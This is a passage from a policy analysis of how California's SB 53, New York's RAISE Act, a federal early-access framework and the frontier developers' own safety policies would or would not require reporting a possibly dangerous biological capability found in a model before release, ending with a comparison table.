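The state would probably learn of these findings late, because summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. If the rule had applied in 2025, with summaries due at the end of each quarter, a finding made shortly before the release of Claude Opus 4 would have reached the state on 30 June, 39 days after the launch. For GPT-5, the delay would have been 54 days.

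The information might also go no further than Cal OES. The law allows Cal OES and the attorney general to share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the federal government, but that provision does not mention the internal-use summaries. The law separately requires Cal OES to restrict those summaries to staff with a specific need to know. California could therefore have a company's assessment of a dangerous model that CAISI, which has biological testers, never sees.

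An employee could still report the finding to the authorities. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. It would not protect most of the outsiders who tested the 2025 models, because legislators removed contractors from the protection. An employee who thought the new safeguards were adequate would also have little reason to report the finding.

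California may yet require more. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that the governor, after rejecting a tougher law, had ordered new safety rules that revived parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. Such standards could include a duty to report test results, which SB 53 does not contain.

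### New York from January 2027

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) would not yet apply to the company, because it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, all developers of frontier models will have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers will also have to publish a safety framework and follow it.

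New York is stricter than California about when companies must report an incident. They have 72 hours instead of 15 days, and must report if they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described California's duty as applying only once an incident has definitely occurred.

The "reasonable belief" standard requires a company to believe that an *incident* has occurred, so it doesn't help when the company's doubt is about what its model can do. It would help if, for example, the company suspected that a user had already obtained dangerous instructions and someone had been harmed.

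Whether a test result could itself be an incident depends on how the law defines a critical safety incident. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the March amendments brought some key definitions into line with California's, though other provisions still differ markedly. This definition seems likely to be one of those that now match, since the rewrite was largely meant to adopt California's language. If so, New York would not require an incident report either.

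New York, however, will have a specialised regulator. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, that can issue rules and will publish an annual report on AI safety. The office could issue rules asking for more detail about biological testing, but an agency cannot easily use a rule to widen a term that the statute defines.

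### The federal early-access arrangement

The federal government is the most likely to learn of the finding before release, though no federal law requires the company to report it. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up what it calls a voluntary framework. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that section 3 requires national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They must then design a process through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the framework. Under the order, the government can have access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before its release.

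The benchmark measures hacking abilities, and Just Security also describes it as specific to cybersecurity. It is therefore a poor way to find a biological danger, and could miss a model like ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI treated as High in biology but placed below High in hacking.

The framework officials drew up in the summer seems broader than the order. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks". A possible biological weapons risk should count as a national security risk, so the framework would probably cover the model in the example, and perhaps all four 2025 models. But it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so a company could argue that a model that only matches its rivals does not qualify.

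The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. If the company in the example released its model that way, the government would have no early access under the framework. Early warning is arguably more valuable for an open model than for a closed one, because the company cannot filter an open model's answers or withdraw it later.

There is good reason to doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress's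 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agrees. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action against Anthropic as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 and suggested that it may preview how the administration will regulate AI.

A company that had seen this happen would be taking a considerable commercial risk if it released a dangerous model without telling the government first. It would probably offer early access and explain its biological finding, if only to avoid a forced withdrawal later. The threat of withdrawal is a stronger incentive than any of the companies had in 2025, but it depends on fear of what officials might do, and a new administration or a friendlier relationship with this one could quickly weaken it.

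Early access would still not amount to formal notice, because no known part of the framework requires the company to share its own results or to say that it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold. The 30 days are also a maximum. For GPT-5, a full 30 days would have begun on 8 July 2025, five days before the date of the earliest version that SecureBio tested. To give officials the full period, OpenAI might have had to delay the launch or let them start with an unfinished model.

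The public would probably learn nothing from this process. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration had reviewed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the framework requires companies to report test results, which officials would receive them, or what happens to a company that withholds them.

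The government has also restricted what its own testers can publish. In June, Gizmodo cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out the order. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the pause either ended quickly or did not apply to them. In either case, those assessments don't make it much more likely that CAISI would publish a biological finding about an American model.

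None of these American rules requires a report to British officials. They would have to rely on the access the company voluntarily gives UK AISI, or on what the company published.

### What became of the companies' own promises

Anthropic promised in 2025 that it "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity". It dropped that promise from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and did not restore it in version 3.4, effective 8 July. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon, the company now promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections and "publish updates in our Risk Reports".

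Anthropic publishes one of these new reports every three to six months, covering its test results, its safeguards and its view of the remaining risk. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must also publish an analysis of that model. If the company in the example followed this policy, it would probably have to publish such an analysis. If it judged the model to be only a small improvement, it could wait for the next regular report.

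The public now gets more than it did under the old policy, which promised only summaries, but Anthropic no longer makes a separate promise to the government. It has also dropped most of what it had said about models that stay inside the company. The 2025 policy said that Anthropic would "likely" share evaluation details of such models with a US government entity. Version 3.0 replaced this with a duty to publish, within 30 days, a discussion of any internal model posing significant risks, including biological ones, beyond those of its public models. By version 3.4 that duty covered only risks from misaligned models and automated research, so an internal model that was dangerous solely because of its biological abilities would no longer trigger it.

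Anthropic's one remaining commitment to inform officials applies to a higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If a model reaches it, Anthropic will identify the most worrying ways someone could use the model, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and "share this content with policymakers". An official might find that more useful than a one-line notice, but the commitment does not specify which policymakers or when. It also would not apply to a model like Opus 4, which Anthropic assessed against the lower threshold.

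Anthropic has also changed the higher threshold. In February it covered models that could significantly help a moderately resourced team backed by experts. Since version 3.3, in May, it has covered models that could replace one of the few hundred or so leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. The new threshold is probably harder to meet, although Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm involved, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse.

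In the post explaining the rewrite, Anthropic did not mention the notice clause, but it discussed findings like the one in the example, using biology to illustrate a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial had not settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had once hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments to act, but it concluded that its uncertainty made for a weak case.

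That is a reasonable explanation of why a finding might not change government policy, but a poor reason to stop telling the government about it. Anthropic's other main argument was that a company could not afford or carry out some of the strongest safeguards alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, was sympathetic, judging it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. But sending an official a short message takes almost no money or effort and does not depend on what competitors do. Anthropic may have thought the clause redundant, since it already publishes its findings and gives CAISI access to its models.

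The timing matters because SB 53 had just introduced penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers that fail to comply with their own published frameworks. For the first eight weeks of 2026, the law was in effect and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still included the promise to notify the government. California probably could not have enforced that promise even then, because Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements, and that framework describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state does not enforce.

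Google DeepMind has issued versions 3.0 and 3.1 of its framework since the 2025 releases. It now also uses Tracked Capability Levels, which would give a government earlier warning only if reaching one triggered a disclosure. The February 2025 clause on sharing information with governments did not cover Deep Think, and it would not cover the model in the example either, because that model's status is undecided and the company has added safeguards.

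OpenAI's April 2025 framework had no clause about notifying governments. The company's agreement with CAISI remains the more likely way for officials to learn early that a model has been classified as High. SB 53 now requires OpenAI, like Anthropic, to publish much of what it had voluntarily promised to publish.

### The rules applied to the example

Of the rules in force or about to take effect by December 2026, only the EU's code of practice clearly requires a company to send a regulator its biological risk assessment, and it too allows delivery on launch day. The table shows what the newer American rules and the companies' policies would require for the model in the example.

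| Rule | Is a report due, and to whom? | By when? | With what content? | Would the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| SB 53, transparency report | Yes, to the public | On or before release | Summary of risk assessments, results and outsiders' involvement | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | To Cal OES, if the company assessed risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the company's own schedule | Summary of that assessment | No |
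| RAISE Act, incident report | Probably not | Within 72 hours if it did apply | Not applicable | No |
| RAISE Act, transparency report | Yes, to the public | For releases from 1 January 2027 | Report on the model | Yes |
| Federal early-access framework | No known duty to report; the government may get the model | Up to 30 days before release | Access to the model; other terms secret | Probably not |
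| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Yes, to the public; no notice to a government | At release if the model is significantly more capable, otherwise within the regular cycle | Analysis of the model's risks | Yes, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind's clause, February 2025 wording | No | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not through this clause |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 version | Yes, to the public; no notice to a government | No deadline | Tests, results and reasons for release | Yes, with redactions |
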